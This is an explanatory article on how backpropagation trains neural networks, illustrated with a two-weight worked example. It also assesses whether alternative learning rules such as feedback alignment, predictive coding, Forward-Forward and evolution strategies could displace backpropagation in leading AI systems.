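# How likely is a paradigm shift away from deep learning trained by backpropagation?

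## How backpropagation trains a neural network

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses neural networks with many layers. Almost all leading AI systems, including the language models behind chatbots and coding agents, are networks of this kind, and their developers train them with backpropagation. This algorithm computes how each adjustable number in a network should change to reduce the network's errors. Researchers have proposed many other ways for networks to learn, and some expect backpropagation to be replaced eventually. A replacement would have to do the same job with a practical amount of computing resources.

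### Networks, weights and losses

A neural network is a large mathematical formula arranged in layers. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture. Each layer consists of units, and each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a simple curve. Without the curve, a stack of layers would be no more powerful than a single layer. The numbers the units produce are called activations, and the last layer's activations are the network's output. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

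A neural network stores what it learns in its weights. These start out random, so the network's first outputs are useless. The loss is a single number that shrinks as the output gets closer to the desired one. Each weight has a slope, which is the rate at which the loss changes when that weight alone increases slightly. A slope of -2 means that raising the weight by 0.001 lowers the loss by about 0.002. The gradient is the list of slopes for all the weights. In each training step, the computer runs a forward pass, computes the gradient and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this step many times with new examples.

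Strictly speaking, backpropagation only computes the gradient. A separate procedure, the optimiser, uses the gradient to change the weights. The simplest optimiser, gradient descent, changes each weight in proportion to the gradient for that weight. Adam, a popular alternative, also keeps running averages of past gradients. Developers can change the optimiser and still use backpropagation.

### A worked example with two weights

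Suppose a network has one input, one middle unit and one output, with no nonlinear activation function. The input is 1 and the first weight is 0.5, so the middle unit's activation is 0.5. The second weight is 2, so the output is 1. If the target is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is ½ × (1 − 2)² = 0.5.

The backward pass starts at the loss. Half the squared error has a slope equal to output minus target, here -1, so a small rise in the output lowers the loss by the same amount. The output is the second weight times the middle activation of 0.5, so raising that weight raises the output half as much, and the weight's slope is -1 × 0.5 = -0.5. The first weight affects the output through the middle activation, so the activation's slope is needed first. Raising the activation raises the output twice as much, because the second weight is 2, so the activation's slope is -1 × 2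 = -2. The input is 1, so raising the first weight raises the activation by the same amount, and the first weight's slope is -2 × 1 = -2.

Multiplying slopes along a chain of effects like this is the chain rule of calculus. Backpropagation applies the chain rule backward from the loss, so it computes the -1 at the output only once and uses it for both weights.

Both slopes are negative, so both weights should rise. With a step size of 0.1 the first weight goes up by 0.2 and the second by 0.05:

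| | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.816 |
| Second weight | 2 | 2.05 | 2.090 |
| Output (target 2) | 1 | 1.435 | 1.705 |
| Loss | 0.5 | 0.160 | 0.044 |

The step has to be small because the slopes are accurate only near the current weights. With a step size of 1, both weights would become 2.5, the output would be 6.25 and the loss would rise to about 9.

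### From two weights to millions

In a real network each unit feeds many units in the next layer, so a change in its activation reaches the loss by many routes, and the chain rule adds them up. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, set out the calculation layer by layer. In modern notation, write δⱼ for the slope of the loss with respect to the sum entering unit j, and wⱼᵢ for the weight on the connection from unit i to unit j. For a unit i one layer earlier,

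δᵢ = f′(zᵢ) × Σⱼ wⱼᵢ δⱼ

where zᵢ is the sum entering unit i and f′ is the slope of its curve at that point. The slope for any weight leading into unit i is δᵢ times the activation at the other end of the connection. A single sweep from the last layer to the first yields every slope in the network.

Backpropagation offers an answer to the credit assignment problem, the problem of deciding which parts of a network to change, and how, after an error. This is hard for hidden units, which lie between the input and the output, because the training data specify only the correct output. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. Given a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", the network had to name the relative. After training on 100 of the 104 possible facts, it got the other four right, though four facts are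 a small test. The main finding was that the hidden units had learned features that the input, which gave each person a separate unit, did not encode. One hidden unit separated the English from the Italians, another tracked the generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family.

Because the procedure only moves toward lower error, it can get stuck where no small change to the weights helps, even though other weights would give much lower error. Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged this risk, but in their experience it occurred only in networks with barely enough connections for the task, and adding a few more gave the procedure a way around such points. Today's networks have plenty of connections.

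### Why the gradient is cheap

A more obvious way to find a slope is to nudge the weight and measure how the loss changes. Raising the first weight in the example from 0.5 to 0.51 changes the output to 1.02 and lowers the loss by 0.0198, to 0.4802. Dividing the change in loss by the nudge of 0.01 gives an estimated slope of -1.98, close to the true -2. But every weight needs its own nudge and forward pass, and the starting point needs one more, so n weights take n + 1 passes. The estimate is also never exact. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, points out that rounding error distorts the estimate when the nudge is tiny, and curvature does when it is large. The network in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) had 60 million weights, so this method would have taken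 about 60 million forward passes for a single training step.

A backward pass computes the slopes for all the weights using about as much computation as two forward passes. A layer performs one large multiplication in the forward pass and two of about the same size in the backward pass, one to get the slopes for its own weights and one to compute the error signal for the layer before it. (The first layer skips the second multiplication.) Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI counted the operations and found a ratio of backward to forward computation close to 2:1 for deep networks that process many examples at a time, with a range from 1:1 to 3:1 for less common designs. Their measurements agreed, though the tool they used miscounts some operations. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts a forward pass at roughly two operations per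 weight for each example in many common layers, so a full training step takes about six.

The saving in neural networks is one case of a general fact about computation, which mathematicians call the cheap gradient principle. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) credits Phil Wolfe with observing that the ratio of the time needed to compute a gradient to the time needed to compute the function itself stays below a constant, however many parameters there are. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts this ratio below 6 and typically at 2 to 3, while the textbook *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at 4 to 5 in many cases. The principle depends on working backwards, because the time needed to carry slopes forwards through a calculation grows with the number of inputs, while the time needed to carry them backwards grows with the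 number of outputs. Training has millions or billions of inputs (the weights) and one output (the loss), so it suits the backward direction about as well as any problem can.

A method that dropped the backward pass entirely and still learned as much from every step would therefore cut the arithmetic by a factor of three at most. Larger gains would have to come from reducing memory use or time spent waiting, or from machines that work differently from the chips developed around backpropagation.

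### What the algorithm requires

Every part of the network between a weight and the loss must be differentiable, meaning that it has a usable slope. Rumelhart and colleagues noted that any curve with a bounded slope would work. The units of the earliest neural networks did not meet this requirement, because they produced 0 below a threshold and 1 above it. This step is flat everywhere except at the jump, where it has no slope. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope, so a slope of zero leaves no signal to pass back. Modern networks often use a curve with a sharp corner, which causes no trouble in practice, but a hard yes-or-no decision in the middle of a network still blocks the signal unless the designer replaces it with a smooth approximation.

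Backpropagation also needs memory. In the worked example, the slope for the second weight was the error times the middle activation, so the computer had to keep that activation, 0.5, until it had calculated the error. In a large network, it has to keep the activations from every layer for every example in the batch. In the worst case, according to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning*, storage grows in proportion to the number of operations in the calculation. Developers can save memory by discarding activations and recomputing them later, but this requires extra arithmetic. In *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, a survey of network designs and learning rules, Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) call the storage of activations the main obstacle to scaling up plain layered networks. A network in use, with its weights fixed, avoids most of this storage because it can discard most activations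 once the next layer has used them.

Backpropagation also makes the first layer wait after it finishes its forward computation. It must hold its activations, and cannot update, until all the later layers have run and the error signal has travelled back through them in reverse order. *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki et al., 2016) describes a layer that must wait through this whole cycle as update locked, and calls the wait for the returning error backwards locking. The paper concedes that the wait seems harmless for a simple network, but it matters more when the parts of a system run at different speeds. For example, if many separate systems build on one shared network, all of them must finish and return their errors before the shared network can update, so it trains at the pace of the slowest.

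The last requirement is easy to miss because computers meet it automatically. In the example, the error signal passed back through the second weight on its way to the first and was multiplied by 2, the same number the forward pass had used. With many units per layer, the forward pass multiplies by a grid of weights, and the backward pass multiplies by the same grid with rows and columns swapped. A computer reads the same memory for both passes. A physical system whose connections carry signals only one way would need a second set of connections for feedback and some way to keep the two sets matched while the weights change. This is the weight transport problem. *Deep Learning without Weight Transport* (2019) describes it in the brain, where forward and feedback connections are physically separate and no known mechanism keeps them matched. Whether the brain gets by with something similar is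 an open question.

Exactly matched weights seem to be necessary for getting the true gradient, but it looks as if a rougher signal can sometimes train a network too. In *How Important Is Weight Symmetry in Backpropagation?*, Liao, Leibo and Poggio (2015) gave the feedback connections random strengths and tested the networks on 15 classification datasets. The networks did as well as ordinary ones or better, as long as each feedback weight had the same sign as its forward partner and the training included certain stabilising steps. However, these networks were small by current standards.

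### Origins and present use

Several people discovered backpropagation. Seppo Linnainmaa worked out the general backward method in his 1970 Finnish master's thesis, and Paul Werbos described its use for training neural networks in his 1974 Harvard dissertation, then struggled for years to get the work published. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams reinvented it, and their 1986 paper made it widely known. The Nobel Committee's *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* acknowledges the earlier work and gives the three more credit for showing that networks with a hidden layer could learn tasks that are impossible without one. From the mid-1990s, several American banks used such networks to read handwritten digits on cheques, but many researchers thought that training much deeper networks was infeasible. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues did it by training the layers one at a time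 with a different learning rule and using backpropagation only for the final adjustment. Other methods later made the layer-by-layer training unnecessary. The turning point came in 2012, when Krizhevsky and colleagues entered a version of their network in an annual image-recognition contest. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. MIT Technology Review's *Is AI Riding a One-Trick Pony?* (2017) attributes the 26-year wait between the 1986 paper and this result to a lack of computing power, which is a reason not to dismiss a learning rule merely because it performs poorly on the computers of its time.

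Every main stage of training a language model today uses backpropagation. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment in a text. The loss is high when the actual next one had a low probability, and backpropagation carries that error back through all the layers. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' questions. Reinforcement learning uses backpropagation less directly, because the model writes whole answers and gets back only a score, for instance from a program that checks whether its code works, and backpropagation can't trace that score back to the weights. The usual methods instead use backpropagation to calculate how each weight affects the probability the model gave its own answer, then adjust the weights to raise that probability after a good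 score and lower it after a bad one. Neural networks more broadly use a wider variety of learning rules. Of the 32 pairings of network design and learning rule that Al Mubasher and Awad classified, 16 rely on standard backpropagation, including the transformer, the design behind most language models, and 7 more use approximate or indirect gradients. They chose the 32 to represent different designs, so these counts don't measure how common each one is, but they also found that the largest systems mostly use backpropagation or its close relatives.

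## What would count as a paradigm shift

A prediction that something will replace backpropagation is hard to check unless the forecaster specifies what would have to disappear. *For the Record* (2023), a forum post from an anonymous account, predicted that deep learning would not be enough to create a superintelligence. It roughly defined deep learning as using a very large number of parameters, at least millions, that start out random, sit in largely uniform layers and change "via a simple algorithm like backpropagation". One reader replied that the odds depended heavily on the details, such as how much of the system could be something other than deep learning. The definition also covers an ordinary network that learns by a different simple algorithm, so backpropagation could disappear while deep learning continued.

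### Five kinds of change

The most familiar kind of change is a new architecture, a new arrangement of units and connections. Earlier language networks read a text one word at a time and carried a running memory forward. The transformer, introduced in 2017, instead let every position in the text draw directly on the others. It soon became the standard design for language modelling, but its developers trained it with backpropagation, like its predecessors. Al Mubasher and Awad list eight designs for handling sequences, from the simple recurrent network of 1990 through the transformer to newer alternatives such as Mamba, and all eight learn from exact gradients.

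The survey calls the general pattern the forward-backward disconnect, meaning that researchers have come up with very different ways for networks to compute but far fewer ways to train them at scale. Some of the networks it covers follow a differential equation, some exchange brief pulses, and some settle into an equilibrium. The equilibrium networks have no fixed stack of layers to go back through, but they still get their gradient by solving a second set of equations. The survey's seven pairings with approximate or indirect gradients use seven different mechanisms, so no single rival to backpropagation stands out among them.

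A new training objective changes what the loss measures. For example, researchers can train a network to solve a physics problem by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the network's output violates the relevant equation. The network can be a plain layered one, and backpropagation still computes the gradient. Adding reinforcement learning to language model training also changed the objective.

A new learning rule replaces the procedure for calculating weight changes but can leave the network's architecture unchanged. In the Forward-Forward algorithm, which Hinton proposed in 2022, the network makes two forward passes, one on real data and one on false data. Each layer adjusts its own weights to produce strong activations for the real data and weak ones for the false data, without receiving an error signal from later layers. Researchers could train the same layered network with either Forward-Forward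 or backpropagation.

New hardware does not necessarily bring a new learning rule. Neuromorphic chips imitate features of nervous systems, such as pulses and memory placed beside computation. According to Al Mubasher and Awad, developers typically train large pulse-based networks on ordinary graphics chips, using a form of backpropagation, and then move the finished network to the neuromorphic chip. Some researchers also want to bring the error signal onto the chip. EBRAINS's *Using noise to regulate information flow in neural networks* describes a method from the University of Bern and its partners that uses small differences in pulse timing to keep forward and feedback connections matched. If the method works at scale, neuromorphic hardware would extend the use of backpropagation.

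The most radical change would be a leading system that is not a neural network at all, such as one that searches for explicit programs or logical rules. *For the Record* also made this stronger prediction, which would be wrong if the system had even a few neural layers for processing images. A shift away from backpropagation doesn't require eliminating every neural layer.

### Two meanings of "paradigm"

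The philosopher Thomas Kuhn made the phrase "paradigm shift" famous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, he held that periods of stable growth in science alternate with revolutions, and that theories from different periods can be hard to compare in certain deep ways, which he called incommensurability. A Routledge guide to his work distinguishes several senses in which he used "paradigm". The broadest is the whole network of theory, values and goals that guides a scientist's daily work. Deep learning is arguably a paradigm in this sense, but backpropagation is only one part of it.

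In 1982 the economist Giovanni Dosi applied the idea of a paradigm to technology. He described a technological paradigm as a model of a technology together with the problems engineers try to solve within it, such as the microprocessor and the effort to make it smaller and faster. This is closer to what people mean when they ask about the future of backpropagation.

In Kuhn's sense, a paradigm shift starts when findings pile up that the old framework can't accommodate, but engineers will drop a method that works well if another does the same job more cheaply. They can usually compare two learning rules directly by training the same network on the same text with each and measuring the loss, so incommensurability is mostly not a problem. It could become one if the new rule needed its own chips and its advantages lay in energy use or in learning after deployment, because supporters of each rule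 might then disagree about what to measure.

### A question that someone could settle

Displacement is the state in which most new leading AI systems get most of their training from something other than end-to-end backpropagation. Training is end-to-end when the gradient of the final loss reaches every weight that the developers are adjusting. Two forecasters could still disagree about whether displacement had happened, so a workable question has to fix several details in advance. One reasonable version is this:

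| Detail | Rule |
|---|---|
| Which systems | The ten new general-purpose models that score highest in a calendar year on a broad public index, with at most two from any developer |
| What share | In at least six of the ten, more than half of the training computation before release serves weight updates that do not come from end-to-end backpropagation |
| By what date | The condition holds for two years running, and the second year ends by the forecaster's deadline |
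| Who judges | Three researchers with no ties to the developers decide by majority, and assume backpropagation where they find no evidence of anything else |

The cap of two per developer stops one company's family of models from deciding the answer. The share refers to all the computation that serves an update, because counting only backward passes would understate backpropagation's share. Reinforcement learning, for example, spends much of its computation on forward passes, while the model writes out answers. If backpropagation then turns the scores into weight changes, all of that computation counts towards backpropagation's share.

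The two-year condition guards against false alarms. Soon after 2006, when researchers trained the deepest networks layer by layer, a judge might have declared that backpropagation had been displaced, but that displacement would have ended by 2012.

The evidence is the weakest part because developers often keep their training methods secret. Under the default in the last row, judges would recognise a secret shift late or not at all. The opposite default would be worse because it would count any model with an undisclosed training method as a replacement.

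### Partial uses

Another learning rule could become common without displacing backpropagation, most likely in fine-tuning. In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) used random changes to the weights to improve the reasoning of language models, and their method was competitive with a standard form of reinforcement learning. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a related method that samples random variations of a pretrained model and combines the successful ones into a single update. Both methods start from language models that have already been pretrained, and pretraining is where backpropagation is used most.

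Small devices are another possible niche. Intel's Loihi, a neuromorphic chip, can change its own connections as it runs, though Al Mubasher and Awad note that learning on such chips is restricted to local rules. A sensor that adapted to its surroundings this way might be very useful, but it would not change how developers train the leading models.

The harder case is a model that learns by backpropagation first and by another rule later. Suppose a developer uses 60% of a model's training computation for ordinary pretraining and 40% for reinforcement learning by random search. That model does not count towards displacement, but it would if the shares were reversed. Any definition based on shares needs a cutoff, and outsiders can at least try to estimate computation. The cutoff may still seem arbitrary, since the model would learn language through backpropagation either way.

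The count excludes learning after release. *Forward Pass Domain Adaptation (Without Cross-Layer Backpropagation)* (2026) illustrates how a finished model might keep learning with little compute. For a weight in the middle of a transformer, the method computes the slope that the weight would have if every later layer passed its input through unchanged. The error can then go directly from the output to that weight, without a backward pass through the layers between. If millions of copies of a model learned this way for years, they might do more learning after release than before it. The total would be hard to measure, so a forecaster who expects this should ask a separate question about it.

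### Harder cases

Some new methods cut a network into blocks, run backpropagation inside each block and pass no gradient between them. *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pretrained language models of up to 2 billion weights in two or four blocks, and their average accuracy stayed within one point of ordinary backpropagation. Sakana AI's *DiffusionBlocks* trains one block at a time and reports results that match end-to-end training on image and language models. Neither method trains the network end to end, so a leading model trained this way would count towards displacement.

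Block-wise training should count as a paradigm shift only within a limit, because developers already train some components separately, such as an image encoder that they later attach to a language model. A sensible limit is that no gradient may cross more than half of the network's layers, so two equal blocks would just qualify. Developers would still use the chain rule for all credit assignment within each block, and they could keep most of their software and chips. Forecasters should therefore give one probability that counts block-wise training as a shift and another that doesn't, since the two could be far apart.

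Spiking networks, which send signals as all-or-nothing pulses, look very different from ordinary networks but often learn in nearly the same way. Developers keep the pulse in the forward pass but replace its slope with that of a smooth curve in the backward pass. Training with these surrogate gradients does not count as displacing backpropagation, because an error signal still travels from the final loss back to every weight. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (2026) applies random search to spiking networks instead, and a leading model trained this way would count.

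Random search is harder to classify than it looks, because its updates can come to resemble the true gradient. In the worked example with two weights, the first weight had a slope of -2 and the second a slope of -0.5. If both weights rise by the same tiny amount, the loss changes at a rate of -2.5 per unit of movement. If the first rises and the second falls, the rate is -1.5. Multiplying each direction by its rate gives (-2.5, -2.5) and (-1.5, 1.5). The average of these two is (-2, -0.5), so the search has found the exact gradient without a backward pass.

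Large networks have far too many directions to try them all, so in practice the average is noisy. Sarkar and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of problems, the updates converge to the true gradient as the network grows, provided the random changes shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of weights. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) found that the same method recovers the gradient exactly when the loss is a quadratic function of the weights, however large the random changes are. *An Educated Guess* (2026) deliberately seeks this resemblance to the gradient, using information from the forward pass to choose better directions to search.

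Random search counts as a replacement because backpropagation is a particular way of computing the gradient, and random search does without most of what it requires. The computer need not store activations for a backward pass, the network can contain hard yes-or-no steps, and no layer has to wait for an error signal. But a network trained by random search may well end up with similar contents to one trained by backpropagation, because it has followed roughly the same gradient.

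### The survey's threshold

Al Mubasher and Awad set a different test. They claim that the largest demonstrations use backpropagation or its close relatives. They would revise this claim if a strictly local learning rule, with comparable training computation, matched backpropagation's accuracy on the full ImageNet dataset, which has photographs in 1,000 categories, or on a GPT-class language model. A strictly local rule, as they define it, sends no error signal back through the network, even through random or roughly matched feedback connections. They found no such result in their last full literature search, in June 2026.

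The strict wording excludes some methods that nearly qualify. A rule that learns its own feedback connections classified 76.6% of ImageNet images correctly, against 77.1% for backpropagation in the same network, but it is excluded because it sends errors back. Rules that send no errors back are much less accurate. The best Forward-Forward result in the survey is 26.2% of images correct, compared with 76.2% for a standard network trained by backpropagation. *The Price of Locality* (2026) argues that the problem is structural, because current methods of the Forward-Forward type cannot get below a certain floor in training. If that is right, more computation alone won't be enough for them to meet the threshold.

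The threshold is a good scientific test because a single published experiment could meet it. It is much less useful as a sign that backpropagation is being displaced. "GPT-class" could describe models that differ in size by a factor of a thousand, and a rule that worked on the smallest might fail on the largest. Block-wise training could also displace backpropagation without meeting the threshold, because it is not strictly local. Random search is hard to classify too, because it sends no error through the network but bases every update on a score for the whole network.

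The threshold also leaves out most of what determines how expensive a method is to run. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) bases the practical case for local rules on parallel updates, less communication between layers and possibly lower energy use, given suitable hardware. Suppose a local rule needed three times as much arithmetic as backpropagation but ran on chips that used a tenth of the energy per operation. It would fail the requirement of comparable computation but cut the energy bill by 70%. The threshold doesn't require adoption either, so a university group could meet it with one training run while every leading developer kept using backpropagation.

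## Learning rules that avoid a full backward pass

In the two-weight example, the slope for the first weight was the output error, -1, multiplied by the second weight, 2. A learning rule without a full backward pass needs a substitute for that 2, or must train the first weight on something other than the output error. Researchers have tried both. Some substitutes now perform nearly as well as backpropagation in image recognition, and in 2026 a method that stops the gradient at a few points inside the network nearly matched backpropagation on language models with 2 billion weights. Rules that train each layer with no signal from later layers still perform much worse.

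### Feedback through random weights

Feedback alignment sends the error back through connections with fixed random strengths. Suppose the feedback connection in the example has a strength of 1. The first weight then receives a signal of -1 instead of -2, so it moves in the right direction but half as fast. If the random strength is -1, the signal is +1 and the first weight falls, which makes the output worse at first, but the network recovers. The second weight is updated using the true error times the middle activation. Once the first weight drops below zero, that activation is also negative, so the second weight starts to fall. With very small steps, the loss rises from 0.5 to about 6.8 and then drops to zero, leaving the weights at about -2.43 and -0.82. The second weight now has the same sign as the feedback connection, so the feedback signal pushes the first weight in the right direction.

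Something similar happens in larger networks, where the forward weights become roughly proportional to the random feedback weights. This is enough for simple tasks but not for hard ones. In the ImageNet tests of *Deep Learning without Weight Transport*, a 50-layer network with fixed random feedback labelled 1.1% of images correctly, compared with 77.1% for backpropagation. The angle between the forward and feedback weights stayed above 80 degrees in most layers, close to the 90 degrees that would mean they were unrelated.

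The same paper's main proposal, the weight mirror, lets the feedback connections learn. From time to time, a layer sends random noise forward instead of real data. In the example, a random number x that enters the second connection comes out as 2x. The product of input and output is 2x², so its average is proportional to the connection's weight, 2. A feedback connection that strengthens with this product, while slowly decaying, settles at a value proportional to that weight without copying it. The weight mirror reached 76.6% on ImageNet, half a point short of backpropagation. A second version, which reached 76.1%, builds on a 1994 idea by Kolen and Pollack. It applies the same changes to the forward and feedback connections and makes both decay slightly at every step, so any initial difference fades away.

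These results are good evidence that a network can learn a hard task without weight transport. But they give developers little reason to switch, because the error still travels back one layer at a time, and every layer has to store its activations until the error arrives.

### Sending the error straight to every layer

Direct feedback alignment sends the output error directly to each layer through random connections, so every layer can update as soon as the forward pass ends, without waiting for the error to pass back through later layers. It also needs only about four operations per weight for each example, compared with six for backpropagation, because the random projection takes almost no compute.

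Filipovich, Cappelli and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws Beyond Backpropagation*, tested whether the saving made direct feedback alignment worth using. They trained language models of 57 million to 509 million weights on up to 30 billion tokens (words or word fragments) of web text, once with each rule, and fitted a curve to the lowest loss each rule reached for a given amount of computation. The fitted loss fell by about 15% for every tenfold increase in computation with backpropagation and by about 9% with direct feedback alignment, so the gap widened with scale.

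The comparison's setup favored direct feedback alignment, because it allowed backpropagation inside each transformer block and did not count the compute this used. Even when Filipovich and colleagues assumed that the backward pass and the weight updates took no compute, direct feedback alignment was never the better choice at any compute budget. They noted that new techniques might still close the gap, and that they had studied only one alternative to backpropagation. Still, the study gives reason for caution about results from a single small model, because a rule that looks competitive at one size can fall steadily behind as models grow.

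*Scaling Direct Feedback Learning with Jacobian Alignment Guarantees* (Caillon, Fagnou and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method, GrAPE, which replaces the fixed random feedback weights with learned ones. GrAPE changes a layer's activations slightly at random, calculates how the output changes, and adjusts the layer's feedback weights towards the relationship between the two. In the example, raising the middle activation by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02, which gives the missing 2. One random change is enough for one unit, but in a wide layer the resulting estimate is mostly noise. The paper proves that the estimate points in the right direction on average, but for a layer with 1,024 units, the guaranteed similarity from one random change is at most about 0.025, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

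GrAPE therefore also runs ordinary backpropagation on one small batch of examples per epoch (a full pass through the training data). On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories, that is about one batch in 195. These steps raised the accuracy of a 20-layer network from 24.3% to 64.8%, compared with 68.7% for full backpropagation. But they also raised the accuracy of direct feedback alignment with fixed random weights from 20.9% to 59.8%, so most of the improvement came from backpropagation rather than the learned feedback. With one backpropagation step every 50 epochs, GrAPE's accuracy was only 36.8%.

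The learned feedback mattered more in a transformer that Caillon and colleagues trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They measured perplexity, which is lower for better models. A model with a perplexity of 30 predicts as well as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely options. Backpropagation reached 29.8, fixed random feedback 52.0, GrAPE alone 42.3 and GrAPE with the occasional exact steps 33.1. All of these tests still used backpropagation inside each transformer block. When the feedback went to the smaller parts of each block separately, GrAPE's best perplexity was 67.3.

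GrAPE's potential speed advantage is still mostly unrealized. Its main implementation processes the layers one after another and takes 6% to 20% longer per step than backpropagation or direct feedback alignment. But a small prototype that updated the layers of a narrow transformer in parallel took about a third as long per batch as backpropagation.

### Networks that settle before they learn

In predictive coding, the network adjusts its activations before its weights. Each layer's activations predict the next layer's, and the network adjusts them to minimize the sum of the squared prediction errors. In the example, the input is fixed at 1 and the output at the target, 2. The first weight predicts a middle activation of 0.5. From 0.5, the second weight predicts an output of 1, which is too low by 1. The middle activation therefore rises to 0.9, where the sum of the two squared errors is smallest.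 This leaves an error of 0.4 at the middle unit and 0.2 at the output.

Each weight then changes in proportion to the error of the unit it leads to times the activation of the unit it comes from. The first weight's change is proportional to 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 and the second's to 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. This ratio is about 2 to 1, whereas backpropagation would give 4 to 1, but the two rules agree when the output error is very small. The update is completely local, and the output error affects the first weight's update by changing the middle activation.

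The drawback is that the activations in a deep network need many rounds of adjustment to settle for every batch. Al Mubasher and Awad report that one version of predictive coding, which reproduces the true gradient, matched backpropagation on small image datasets but used about a hundred times as much computation.

Equilibrium propagation lets the network settle with its output free, then lets it settle again while a weak force pulls the output towards the target. It estimates each slope from the difference between the two settled states, divided by the strength of the pull. For the predictive coding network above, a pull of strength 0.1 gives estimates of -1.33 for the first weight and -0.42 for the second, and a strength of 0.01 gives -1.90 and -0.49. The estimates approach the true slopes, -2 and -0.5, as the pull shrinks to zero. A physical device that settled by itself could do most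 of this computation without a digital computer, but the original form of the rule needs connections that are equally strong in both directions.

According to the survey's table of the best published results, equilibrium propagation had an error rate of 11.7% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, about 0.6 percentage points worse than backpropagation. The table has no result on full-size ImageNet pictures for either equilibrium propagation or predictive coding. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) has since reported one, for a 10-layer image network that combined the two methods. The correct label was missing from the network's five best guesses for 13.2% of the pictures, compared with 12.2% with backpropagation.

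This is the most impressive result for a rule that sends no separate error signal backwards, though both figures are much worse than the 7% of a standard 50-layer network. Work on language is at an earlier stage. *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) includes tests on WikiText-103 and a collection of very simple stories, but its experiments are small. Its ImageNet test, for instance, uses pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and a network with 7.2 million weights.

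### A separate score for every layer

Forward-Forward, the rule that compares real data with false data, gives up on the output error in the hidden layers. Each layer instead has a score called its goodness, usually the sum of its squared activations. *Adaptive Multi-Scale Goodness Aggregation for Forward-Forward Learning* (2026) gives the formula by which a layer judges whether its input is real:

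probability of real = σ(Σⱼ yⱼ² − θ)

Here yⱼ is the activation of unit j, θ is a threshold, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. In the example, the middle unit has a goodness of 0.5² = 0.25. Training raises the first weight if the input is real, which increases the goodness, and lowers the weight if the input is false. The update does not use the second weight or the target of 2.

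For image classification, the developer can combine each picture with a label and use wrong labels to create the false data. *Beyond Backpropagation* (2025) explains that the standard way to classify a picture with the trained network is to run a forward pass for each possible label and pick the label with the highest total goodness. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, that would take 1,000 passes for a single picture.

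The survey's figure of 26.2% for Forward-Forward on ImageNet comes from Gong, Staszewski and Xu (2025), in *Adaptive Spatial Goodness Encoding*. The abstract of that paper now gives 51.6%. The improvement is large, but Forward-Forward is still about 25 points behind backpropagation:

| Learning rule on ImageNet | Images correct | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment, fixed random weights | 1.1% | 77.1% |
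| Feedback alignment with weight mirrors | 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Predictive coding with equilibrium propagation (label among five best guesses) | 86.8% | 87.8% |
| Forward-Forward | 51.6% | 76.2% |

The Forward-Forward row compares two different networks, so it is less precise than the others. Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026) make a closer comparison in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning*, using a 100-category subset of ImageNet. Their purely layer-by-layer version reached 73.0% accuracy. When they let gradients flow inside small blocks of layers, accuracy rose to 84.0%, 3.6 points below backpropagation, with about half the peak memory use.

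Like Forward-Forward, the rule in *Dendritic Localized Learning* meets the survey's strict definition of local learning. Lv, Xu and colleagues modelled it on the branching inputs of certain brain cells. It needs no matched feedback weights, no global error signal and no separate phases for computing and learning. The survey describes it as competitive with backpropagation on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a small subset of ImageNet, but lists no result on the full ImageNet dataset or on a large language model.

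### Why Forward-Forward falls behind

In *The Price of Locality*, Wu, Liu and Chen give two explanations for the gap. The first is that every layer learns from a moving input. Suppose that only the fifth layer of a network updates while the others stay fixed. Under their assumptions, the distance between its loss and the lowest nearby loss shrinks by at least a constant fraction at every step. In practice all the layers update at once, so each change to the fourth layer alters the activations that the fifth is learning to score. For this case they prove a bound of the form

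average excess loss after k steps ≤ rᵏ × starting excess loss + floor

where r is a number below 1. The first term fades as training continues, but the floor does not. It grows exponentially with how strongly the layers react to changes in their input.

This is only an upper bound on the final excess loss. It does not prove that the loss stops at the floor, and Wu and his co-authors say the floor could be a product of their method of proof. Their evidence for a real floor is an experiment with toy networks of 2 to 16 layers. The loss fell quickly for about 1,000 steps and then flattened out at a level that depended on the number of layers.

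The proof also assumes that activations stay bounded, that goodness changes smoothly, that a layer's loss is not too sensitive to its input, and that the training examples affect the weights in sufficiently different ways at the start. The last assumption is plausible in very wide networks. The guarantee holds only while the weights stay near their random starting values, and the paper does not show that they stay there over a long training run.

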